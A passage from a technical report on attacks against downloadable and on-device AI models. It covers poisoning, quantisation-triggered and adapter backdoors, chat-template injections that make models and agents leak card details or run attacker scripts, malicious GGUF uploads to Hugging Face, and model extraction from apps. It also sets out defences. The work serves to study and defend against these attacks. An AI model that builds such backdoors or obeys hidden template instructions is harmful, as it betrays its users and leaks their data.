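Poisoning also works during fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Someone who fine-tunes a local model on a large dataset from the internet therefore can't rely on the clean examples to cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones.

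Attackers can also use poisoning to reduce a model's availability. Huang and colleagues describe "sponge poisoning", in which altered training examples cause more of a network's internal values to be non-zero. Some chips save time and energy by skipping zeros, so the poisoned model runs more slowly and uses more battery on them, without losing accuracy. On a chip that doesn't skip zeros, the attack may have no effect.

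### Behaviour that appears after compression

A dishonest publisher can also hide bad behaviour using quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The publisher releases full-precision weights that pass the usual tests, but the model misbehaves once someone quantises it, even if the user types nothing unusual.

The attack exploits the rounding of weights that happens when a user compresses a model. Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, so every weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 becomes 0.3. A small part of the model multiplies 100 inputs, all equal to 1, by 100 weights, adds the results, and refuses a request if the total is above 32. The attacker first makes a harmful version in which every weight is 0.30. The total is 30, so this version does not refuse. The attacker then raises each weight to 0.34, which brings the total to 34, so the full-precision model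 refuses as it should. When a user compresses the model, every weight returns to 0.3, the total falls back to 30, and the model no longer refuses.

In a real model, an attacker finds suitable weights by training. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, set out the procedure, which builds on earlier work. The attacker trains a harmful model, then calculates the range within which each weight rounds to the same stored value. For an even step *s* and a rounded value *ŵ*, the range runs from *ŵ* − *s*/2 to *ŵ* + *s*/2. The attacker then trains the model on clean examples but keeps every weight inside its range:

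*w* ← clip(*w* − *ηg*, *ŵ* − *s*/2, *ŵ* + *s*/2)

Here *g* is the gradient of the error on the clean examples, *η* sets the size of each training step, and "clip" moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. This trains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping its compressed form exactly as harmful as before.

This calculation does not work for the most popular GGUF formats, known as k-quants. To convert a model to one of them, a program searches for the scale that best fits a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are enough for the attack to work. They compressed the harmful model and allowed each weight to move only between its original value and its rounded one. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the scales,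 which left about 75 to 82% of weights free to change. In one test with a 5-bit format, the attack's success rate was 1.7% without freezing and 84.6% with it.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B and a common 4-bit GGUF format. The researchers trained a separate altered model for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, compressed |
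|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's in an answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the first altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. Compression lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 65.7% to 64.6%, so a user would have little reason to suspect the file.

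Egashira and colleagues also made single sets of weights that targeted nine GGUF formats at once, so an attacker does not have to guess which one people will choose. The results varied more between formats. Between 11% and 44% of the code was free of detected vulnerabilities, and between 24% and 86% of answers mentioned McDonald's.

The person who compresses the model can spread the hidden behaviour without knowing it. In the scenario the researchers studied, a volunteer converts a harmless-looking model to GGUF and uploads the result.

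### Later tests, and an attack through adapters

An attack designed to take effect only after a model is compressed can fail if the user picks a compression scheme the attacker did not plan for. Dardini and colleagues altered two English-to-Ukrainian translation models so that they swapped terms such as "enemy" and "ally" after compression but never at full precision. When the attacker planned for the 4-bit scheme the user chose, the compressed models swapped 82% and 85% of the terms. When the attacker planned for an 8-bit scheme and the user chose that same 4-bit scheme, the rates fell to 46% for one model and 5% for the other. Two other 4-bit schemes also reduced the first model's rate to 5%, so the number of bits alone does not determine whether an attack works.

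The attack also lowered the models' translation quality at full precision by 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. A strict quality check might therefore have caught the altered models before anyone compressed them. The military messages in the test were synthetic and used a small set of terms, which may have made the swaps easier to learn.

An attacker may not need to alter the main model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, hid the behaviour in an adapter loaded alongside it. A full-precision test runs the main model's original weights *W* with the adapter's contribution *A*, or *W* + *A*, but the user runs the compressed weights *Q*(*W*) with the same adapter, or *Q*(*W*) + *A*. Anyone can calculate a public model's rounding errors, *Q*(*W*) − *W*, in advance. The attacker trains the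 adapter so that the combined model behaves well without those errors and badly with them.

The researchers altered three adapters. After compression, one labelled prohibited content as safe, one labelled negative financial news as neutral, and one called a function of the attacker's choice. Under the five 4-bit schemes they had trained for, the attack succeeded on 48 to 100% of the targeted inputs, compared with at most 7.3% at full precision, which was close to the rate for benign adapters. They had not trained for GGUF, but the attack still worked with a 4-bit GGUF version of the main model, on 44.0% of the targeted financial texts and 55.2% of the targeted function calls. An 8-bit scheme, which rounds more finely, reduced the rate to 12 to 16%. An adapter from someone else can therefore make users vulnerable even if they download the main model from its original maker and compress it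 themselves.

### Editing a finished model

An attacker who had no part in training or publishing a model can still edit the stored file. Models in phone apps usually come in inference-only formats, which makes further training difficult. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by adding a new branch to the model without changing the existing weights.

The branch contains a small network that looks for a trigger in the image and sets a value *m* to 1 if it finds one and 0 if it does not. The altered model then calculates

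output = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

where *a* is the answer the attacker wants and *b* is the original model's answer. This does the job of an "if" statement using only multiplication and addition, so the runtime carries it out like the rest of the model. In a face-recognition app, for example, *a* can be the set of numbers that represents the owner's face. The app will then accept anyone who holds up the trigger sign.

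The trigger detector had only about 31,000 weights, and the attackers did not need the victim's training data to build it. It recognised an alert icon in 89% of test photos that contained one, but a hand-written sign in only 58%. The branch added less than 2 milliseconds to each run and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then tried DeepPayload on 116 Android apps from the Google Play store. In 54 cases the rebuilt app ran without crashing, which they counted as a success. Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the app checked for repackaging. The rest occurred because the tool could not decode the model (18), the model took something other than ordinary images (8), or the data types did not match (2). The successful cases included a payment app with over 100 million downloads. An attacker could replace the models in these 54 apps, but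 the researchers altered only their own copies and no users were harmed. The study is from 2021 and covers only apps built with Google's TensorFlow tools, so the share of vulnerable apps may be quite different today.

An extra branch is visible to anyone who compares the model's structure with the original. TYPHON, an attack that Huang and colleagues cover in their survey and that two of them helped to develop, changes existing weights instead. It first rebuilds the read-only model in an editable form, then calculates new values for selected weights without any training. These changes can either make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor that leaves results on ordinary inputs normal. Finding the right weights is difficult because a model may have millions of them, they affect one another, and the attacker has no gradients to show which ones control the behaviour. TYPHON edits the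 stored file, unlike a memory fault that changes a weight while the model is running.

### Getting the altered copy to a victim

The attacker can reach other people's devices by putting a rebuilt app in an unofficial store and persuading them to install it. If an app downloads its model separately, an attacker who controls the network connection may be able to substitute another file. If the app keeps its model in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app on the same phone can find and replace the file. DeepPayload describes the last two routes but tests only rebuilt apps.

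On a laptop, malware running under the user's account can overwrite the model files of programs such as Jan. But it can also read the user's documents, so an attacker may have little reason to alter the model.

In poisoning and compression attacks, victims download the model themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it but has little control over who they are. A backdoor with a trigger phrase also requires the phrase to reach the model, for example in a document the user gives it. Behaviour that compression switches on doesn't need a trigger phrase, which makes it better suited to attacking local models.

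### What a matching hash or signature proves

A hash is a short value calculated from every byte of a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Users can detect damage or tampering by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the one the publisher lists. The listed hash must come from a source the attacker doesn't control, since anyone who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

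A digital signature links the hash to a secret key, which proves that whoever holds the key approved this exact file. Both checks work well against edits to a stored copy, including those made by DeepPayload and TYPHON, as long as the attacker can't disable the program that does the checking. Li and colleagues recommend that apps check their model's signature each time they run.

Neither check proves that the publisher is honest or that the training data was clean. In the scenario from *Mind the Gap*, the attacker could sign the full-precision model and the volunteer could sign the GGUF version. Both signatures would be valid, and the compressed model would still write insecure code. A user also can't verify a GGUF file against the hash of the original weights, because conversion changes the bytes. Repeating the conversion with the same software and settings might produce an identical file,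 which would show that the volunteer hadn't tampered with the model, but not that the original publisher hadn't.

### Detecting and removing hidden behaviour

Antivirus software is of little use against altered weights. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the 54 altered apps from the DeepPayload study. Such programs mostly look for harmful code, and the attack had not changed any code. Simple measurements of the weights may not help either. In the adapter study, one common measure of the weights' total size was 14.82 for the unaltered moderation adapter and 14.85 for the altered one.

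Testing the compressed model is more effective. In the audit proposed in the adapter study, a tester gives the model the same labelled questions at full precision and after compression. For each category of question, the tester calculates the share of answers that were right before compression and wrong after, and rejects the adapter if that share exceeds a chosen limit. Across three tasks and five compression schemes, the audit caught the altered adapter in 100% of trials in 14 of the 15 combinations and 99% in the other. It wrongly rejected the benign adapter in 4% of trials in one combination, 1% in another and none in the rest.

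These rates probably overstate how well the audit would do against an attacker who expected it. The tester has to allow for ordinary rounding errors, so the limit was 12.5% for the moderation task and 50% for the other two. Under the 50% limit, a hidden behaviour that affected fewer than half of the answers in a category could pass. The GGUF attack on financial texts, which succeeded 44% of the time, might have passed. The tester also needs questions in the category the attacker chose, and must repeat the audit for each compression scheme.

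Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal a backdoor that depends on a secret phrase, because both behave normally without the phrase. Guessing the phrase is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. Changes to the chat template are easier to find because the template is readable text in the same file.

A defender can sometimes weaken hidden behaviour without detecting it. Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression pushes some of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the security of the code, but the right amount of noise depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 began to make the model noticeably worse. Qwen2.5 3B did best with 0.001.

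Li and colleagues defended adapters most successfully by retraining the altered adapter on the compressed model with up to 256 trusted examples. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 75% to 6% on moderation, from 99% to 0.5% on financial texts, and from 94% to 0% on function calls. The much simpler method of removing the smallest 30% of the adapter's values left rates of 68 to 99%. Retraining requires trusted data and some skill, and adding noise before compression requires the full-precision weights. Most people who download a ready-made GGUF file are unlikely to attempt either.

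## How can a downloaded model file harm the computer that loads it?

An attacker can use a model file to install malicious software, as well as to make a model give bad answers. The attacker is whoever publishes the file, or someone who has taken over a publisher's account. Some file formats let the attacker run code as soon as the victim loads the model. With other formats, the attacker needs either a bug in the runtime that a malformed file can trigger, or a further action by the user or an AI agent (a program that lets a model use tools such as a command line).

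### Formats that run code on loading

PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building models, traditionally saves them with pickle, a Python module that turns objects in memory into a file and back. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding those objects. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the instructions can name a function and the values to pass to it. Pickle doesn't restrict the choice of function, so an attacker can pick one that starts another program. Newer versions of PyTorch refuse most such calls by default, but older versions and programs that turn off the restriction are still exposed.

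*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two harmful pickle files from one repository (a publisher's folder for a model) on Hugging Face. Loading them in a controlled test started a command shell, collected details about the computer, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. The site had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this problem by leaving out the instructions. The file starts with a list of tensors (blocks of weights), with each one's name, shape, number type and position. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also refuses a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't add a program at the end.

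A repository can contain harmful code even if its model files use a safe format. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that an accompanying Python script downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows. Someone who checked only the model files would have missed this script. The Hacker News (2026) reported six more repositories with a similar script, four of them with "GGUF" in their names.

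### Why scanners miss harmful files

Picklescan, one of several scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. It misses any dangerous function that is not on the list. According to the security company ReversingLabs, researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found several such functions.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that evaded the scanner Picklescan. The attackers had compressed the files as 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. Picklescan apparently did not recognise the contents as pickle, and two other scanners reported no problem, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The attackers had also deliberately broken the pickle data, and Picklescan could not properly scan a broken file. Python, however, carries out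 pickle instructions one at a time as it reads them, so a harmful instruction near the start takes effect before Python reaches the damaged part. The files looked like a test of the method, and these reports contain no sign that they infected anyone.

Scanners made for pickle files are little help with GGUF files. A 2026 demonstration, *llamafile chat template poc*, hid an instruction in a GGUF file's chat template and tried several scanners on it. ModelScan did not support GGUF, PickleScan did not apply, and ModelAudit did not flag the template. *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, by emaadbs, gives another example of a harmful template that a model scanner passes as clean. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's German security article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), while a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes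 even at 4 bits per weight.

Large totals from scanners are also hard to interpret, because they can include suspicious files that are harmless and leave out harmful files that the scanner missed. Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's library, has examined more than 4 million models and counted about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a little over 1% of the models.

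### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file contains no pickle instructions, but an attacker can put something harmful elsewhere in it. The table lists the file's parts in the order they appear.

| Part | Normal contents | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Format version, number of settings and number of tensors | False numbers that trigger a mistake in the runtime |
| Metadata | Settings, including the chat template | Hidden instructions to the model |
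| Tensor table | Name, shape, number type and position of each tensor | False positions that trigger a mistake in the runtime |
| Padding | A few unused bytes, so that the weights start at a convenient position | Hidden data |
| Weights | The model's numbers | A backdoor, or hidden data |
| After the last tensor | Nothing, apart from possible padding | A complete program |

Attackers have used the metadata and the space after the last tensor against real users. The runtime finds each tensor from its position in the table and never reads beyond the last one, so extra bytes there do not affect how the model loads or answers. The expected length of the file is easy to calculate:

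expected length = start of the weights + largest value of (tensor position + tensor size)

Here each position is counted from the start of the weights. If the file is much longer than these positions imply, somebody has added something to it. The extra length is hard to notice by eye, because a 9-billion-weight model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and an 11-megabyte program would make it only about 0.25% longer.

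A program stored in this space does nothing by itself, because the runtime doesn't load it. Something else has to extract it from the file and start it, and the chat template can make that happen.

### How a template does harm without running code

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language for generating text. In 2024, the security researcher Patrick Peng found that a malicious template could run any Python code on a computer that used llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models from Python, because the tool gave templates access to too many of Python's features. Version 0.2.72 fixed this, and Ollama was not affected, according to the security company JFrog. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted template engine that does not use Python, so the same attack does not work there.

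The restriction keeps a template from opening files or starting programs, but it does not control the text the template produces for the model, because producing that text is the template's normal function. An attacker can therefore use ordinary template features to add an instruction to that text. The user sees only the conversation in the chat window, while the model receives the added instruction in the place reserved for the developer's rules. Models are trained to prioritize instructions in that place over what the user types.

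If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation and *i* the attacker's instruction, the altered template *T′* can be written as

*T′*(*m*) = *i* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

When the trigger is absent, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so no test of its answers can reveal the change. The effect resembles that of a backdoor in the weights but is much easier to produce. The attacker needs only a text editor and a tool that repackages the file, not training data or a powerful computer.

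The model still can't damage the computer just by producing text. A user has to act on the text, or an agent has to run a tool call in it. Fixing the template engine can't prevent either.

### Experiments with poisoned templates

Pillar Security demonstrated the attack in July 2025. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) altered the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini so that the model added a malicious script when someone asked for a web page but answered other requests normally. Fogel also found that Hugging Face showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, which often contains several files compressed to different sizes. An attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a poisoned one in the file that most people download.

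Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displayed templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate changes. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably the attack works. They tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. To separate the effect of the template from that of the trigger phrase, they tested each model with the clean and the poisoned template, both with and without the phrase, using 500 questions per combination. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" made the poisoned template insert an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% with the poisoned template and the phrase, but stayed within about two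 percentage points of the original in the other combinations.

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model normally gave the correct answer, the priesthood, but its answer changed to medicine when the backdoor was active.

A different template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, the models followed it in 90% of answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Switching runtimes therefore doesn't prevent the attack if the new runtime uses the same template.

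The attack can do more damage when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues ran a poisoned 14-billion-weight model in browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The wording of the checkout form triggered the attack, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials without a checkout.

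They also used two standard collections of agent tasks, with 3,868 runs in total. On the first, AgentDojo, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower because it often stuck to the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning before it acted, not because it refused.

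Defences against prompt injection made little difference, because they check the emails and web pages that an agent reads for hostile instructions, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On the second collection, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

These figures measure how well the backdoor works once it is triggered. In most of the experiments, the researchers added the trigger phrase to the prompt themselves. A real attacker would have to guess a phrase that victims are likely to use, or do without a trigger, as one of the attackers on Hugging Face later did.

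### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher with the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Together, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün credits the earlier work on templates and presents these models as real attacks that use the same method.

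The Mir2k account was created on 22 November. It published one "uncensored" model, altered to stop refusing requests, that day and another on 24 November. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program called ollie after the last tensor. In the first file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would not find it. In the second, compression removed the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise a program.

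Both models had clean templates at first. On 26 November, the account replaced them with templates that told the model, in French, to begin every answer with a particular line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Running that line extracted ollie from the model file and started it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account changed the templates again about nine hours later. The first version looked for the model in one fixed place in the Downloads folder, while the second searched all the user's folders (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The attacker may have noticed that the first version failed for people who kept their models elsewhere.

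Ollie is a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. It can steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, takes pictures with the webcam, and mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. Most of the program is a built-in copy of Tor, software that hides where its traffic goes. This description comes from an analysis of the program's code, which doesn't show what ollie did to any particular victim.

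The timdedid account targeted agents instead. On 21 and 22 November, it published three identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, advertised to people who work in computer security. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The phrase is so common that almost any user would trigger the instruction. But the agent also needed permission to run PowerShell, and a model with only 1.7 billion weights might not follow the instruction reliably. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

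### Downloads and victims

The title of Düzgün's article mentions more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and researchers and automated programs download files too. Loading one of the models also did not necessarily infect a computer. A Mir2k user had to run the PowerShell line on Windows, and a timdedid user needed an agent that could and would run the script. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contained the trojan without the instruction to start it. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, as KIberblick points out.

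The figure also leaves out some downloads. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the research, reports that the total was 1,502 at the time of the scan and that most of the increase over the next day came from downloads of the two Mir2k models. Faisal reports a total of 2,807 on 28 November. By then, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy.

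A copy of the timdedid model was still available in Ollama's public library on 29 November, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the copy's hash matched the malicious file's. The removal from Hugging Face also did not affect files that people had already saved.

### How rare are malicious models?

The scan covered 226,310 repositories containing GGUF files and flagged five as malicious, or about one in 45,000. The risk is probably higher for models advertised as uncensored. All five malicious repositories advertised uncensored or similar versions, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a July count of more than 6,500 models with such labels. Five in 6,500 would be about one in 1,300, but the comparison is rough because the counts come from different months and not all the models in the July count are GGUF files. Still,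 people who want an uncensored model usually have to get it from someone other than the original maker, which helps attackers.

Mir2k may have planned to reach more people. The account had also created 12 empty repositories with names such as "Qwen4-27B", apparently to attract people searching for new models.

Other surveys have produced different counts. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found none malicious. It read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it could not have found a program at the end. Another audit, *Canary*, found 24 dangerous templates in 185,000 GGUF models. Twenty tried to run code through the older kind of flaw, and four added hidden instructions, including one from a repository with "test" in its name. Düzgün excluded research samples and security tests by hand, which may explain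 much of the difference between that count of five and *Canary*'s 24. Both counts depend on judgements about what each template is for.

To avoid downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights, Düzgün's scan read only the start and end of each GGUF file, and it could not detect backdoors in the weights or data hidden among them. If a block of quantised weights has a scale factor of zero, every weight in the block is zero whatever whole numbers are stored, so an attacker can replace those numbers with other data. Düzgün showed in the laboratory that this works, but extracting and running the data would take a further step.

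Templates can also mislead an inspector. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker can encode the trigger or spread the suspicious logic across several parts of the template. *PoC*, a demonstration posted on Hugging Face in 2026, uses a file from which inspection tools read a harmless template while llama.cpp uses a different one.

The scan also covered only one site on one day. It did not include private repositories, models that Hugging Face had already removed, or changes that publishers made later. A scan on 25 November would have found normal-looking Mir2k templates, although the program at the end of each file would still have been there. The result is good evidence that crude attacks of this kind were rare on Hugging Face that day, but much weaker evidence about carefully hidden ones.

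### Checking one download

No single check covers all these attacks, but someone who wants to use a particular file can combine several.

The publisher is the first thing to check, because later checks can miss a well-hidden attack. It is safest to follow a link from the model maker's website and to use the maker's GGUF file if there is one. For a volunteer's version, the age of the account and a clear record of how the volunteer made the file are useful evidence. Checking the account's age would have ruled out Mir2k, whose account was only days old. Popularity is poor evidence, because the fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads that The Hacker News says were probably inflated. Checking the publisher doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a respected account, or if an honest volunteer has converted a model with a hidden backdoor.

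Pickle files can run code on loading by design, and choosing safetensors or GGUF instead avoids this. Scripts that come with the model need the same caution as other software from strangers. Neither format ensures that the template or weights are safe, and a malformed GGUF file may still exploit a bug in the runtime.

Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's catches damage and substitution, and comparing it with lists of known malicious files can identify a renamed copy. Recording the hash also lets a user detect later changes. A user who stayed with the first version of a Mir2k model would have avoided the poisoned template but would still have had the trojan on their disk. As with altered weights, a matching hash does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

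Users should inspect the template inside the downloaded file, since the one on the website may be different. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the original maker's version. An added condition that checks for a phrase in the user's message is a strong warning sign. But many publishers change templates for good reasons, so this method also flags harmless files, and a quick reading may miss a disguised change. It is safer to save the maker's template separately and have the runtime use it instead of the one in the model file, which both llama.cpp and Ollama allow. This protects against a poisoned template even if nobody notices it, as long as an attacker can't later rewrite the replacement over the network. Fogel (2026) has proposed that publishers sign and hash templates separately, which would make their origin easier to check.

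Checking the file's length against the tensor table reveals a program added after the last tensor, no matter how the attacker has compressed it, but not data in the padding or the weights. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the length and the template without running the model, and can build a clean copy with the same weights. The clean copy has a different hash, so the user has to verify the original first. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation.

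The last step is to run the model in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine with no network connection, no saved passwords and no access to personal files. This limits the damage from code that runs when the file loads and from an agent that obeys a hidden instruction. Testing in a sandbox may still miss a backdoor, which can stay inactive throughout the test. A sandbox also can't protect a user who copies a command from the chat and runs it on their main system.

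## How are models copied off devices, and what can the copier do next?

The device's owner, who is the victim of a malicious download, is often the attacker when the model is proprietary. They install an app on their own phone and copy the model inside it. The victim is then the model's maker, or someone who relies on the model's decisions, such as a lender whose app checks that an applicant is a real person. The attacker can find the model file in the app, copy the model from memory while it runs, or infer its structure from the power it uses or the traces it leaves in the processor's cache.

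### Finding the file in the app

An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can unpack with free tools. Many developers leave the model inside under a typical file name. Renaming the file does little to hide it, because each common format contains recognisable bytes. For example, according to *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), the characters "TFL3" appear near the start of a model file for TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for phones.

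Encrypting the file defeats this search. To find out which developers encrypted their models, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the entropy of each model file, which is how unpredictable its bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data looks random, so the paper used a threshold of 7.99 to identify it. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

The copier also has to know what input the model expects and what its outputs mean. Free software can display the layers of a model stored in a common format, and the copier can often work out the rest by running test inputs. For example, a model that takes a grid of 224 by 224 points with three values each almost certainly expects colour images.

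### Capturing the model from memory

An app with an encrypted model normally has to decrypt it before use. An attacker can run the app on their own phone, use an instrumentation tool to insert code into it while it runs, and copy the decrypted model from memory. Sun and colleagues usually copied a large block of memory just before the app released it, because by then the model in it was complete and readable. They then searched the block for words and byte patterns that occur in common model formats.

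One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle again. Researchers still captured readable models, because the runtime needed decrypted weights. Keeping those weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can block this attack.

Getting an app to load its model at all was often the harder task. Some apps required a local phone number or bank account before starting the feature that used the model. Sun and colleagues could start the AI features of only 29 of the 82 apps they selected.

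Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these difficulties in *DeMistify* by leaving the model inside the app. Their tool finds the functions through which an app calls its AI library, works out the order of the calls, and writes a script that repeats them inside the app with inputs the attacker chooses. The app passes its licence check, decrypts the model and prepares the input as usual. The attacker doesn't get the weights, but can query the model as often as they like and could resell its answers as an online service.

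### Inferring the structure from outside

If the attacker can't read the app's memory, a side channel may still reveal how the model is built. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers recorded a device's power use while it ran various open-source models. They trained another model to identify a model's structure from these recordings, then used it on recordings of the victim's model.

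DeepCache, another attack in their survey, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads mean the model has displaced that data. Different operations leave different patterns, so the attacker can infer the kinds of layers in the model and their settings.

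An attacker who has recovered only a model's structure still needs the right weights for a working copy, and may have to train them, for instance on the original model's answers to thousands of inputs. The tools for recovering the structure are also fragile. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from its memory traffic, in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. They reproduced its published results, but it failed on models from real apps because the log files were incompatible. These failures may reflect the state of the research software more than the security of the models. Still, someone who owns the phone will usually find it easier to look for the model file or read the phone's memory.

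### How often copying worked

The large studies of Android apps counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with local models, out of 46,753 from Google Play and two Chinese stores | 41% left their models unencrypted |
| Sun and colleagues | 29 apps selected for their encrypted models, whose AI features the researchers could start | Captured models from 18 |
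| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models from around 210,000 app packages, 2020 to 2023 | Copied 48.81% from the packages in readable form |
| Nayan and colleagues | The same models without duplicates, about 3,000 | Copied 33.83% from the packages in readable form |
| Nayan and colleagues | 10 encrypted models | Captured no usable model from memory |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 apps with working local models, from a set of 427,471 on Google Play in September 2021 | Reused the AI service of 82.73% |

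In the study by Nayan and colleagues, the share is higher with duplicates included because the unencrypted models tended to appear in more apps. The results of the two attempts at memory capture seem to conflict, but both samples are small. Nayan and colleagues failed for much the same practical reasons that limited the earlier study, such as apps that required a foreign phone number or blocked the instrumentation tool. Their ten failures are therefore weak evidence that encryption protected the models.

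The 82.73% from *DeMistify* is a share of only those apps that had a local model and that one researcher had installed and run successfully, about 0.4% of the apps collected. It counts working AI services, whether or not anyone could extract the weights. The tool succeeded with 92% of apps that stored models in a custom format, 68% of those with ordinary unencrypted models and 45% of those with encrypted ones. A custom format gave no protection here because the app already contained the code to read it. The lower rate for ordinary models probably had little to do with the models themselves, since many of the 50 failures that Ren and colleagues examined by hand came from limits in the tools they used to analyse and run the apps.

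All these figures describe apps from 2023 or earlier, and developers may protect their models differently now. A more recent study suggests that readable models are still common, at least on Apple's systems. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files that Apple ships with its operating systems. Many of the 1,137 files are copies of the same model for different devices, so the share of distinct models that Apple leaves unencrypted may differ from a third. The researchers also converted 155 of Apple's compiled models into a form that ordinary software could load.

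### Using a copy without paying

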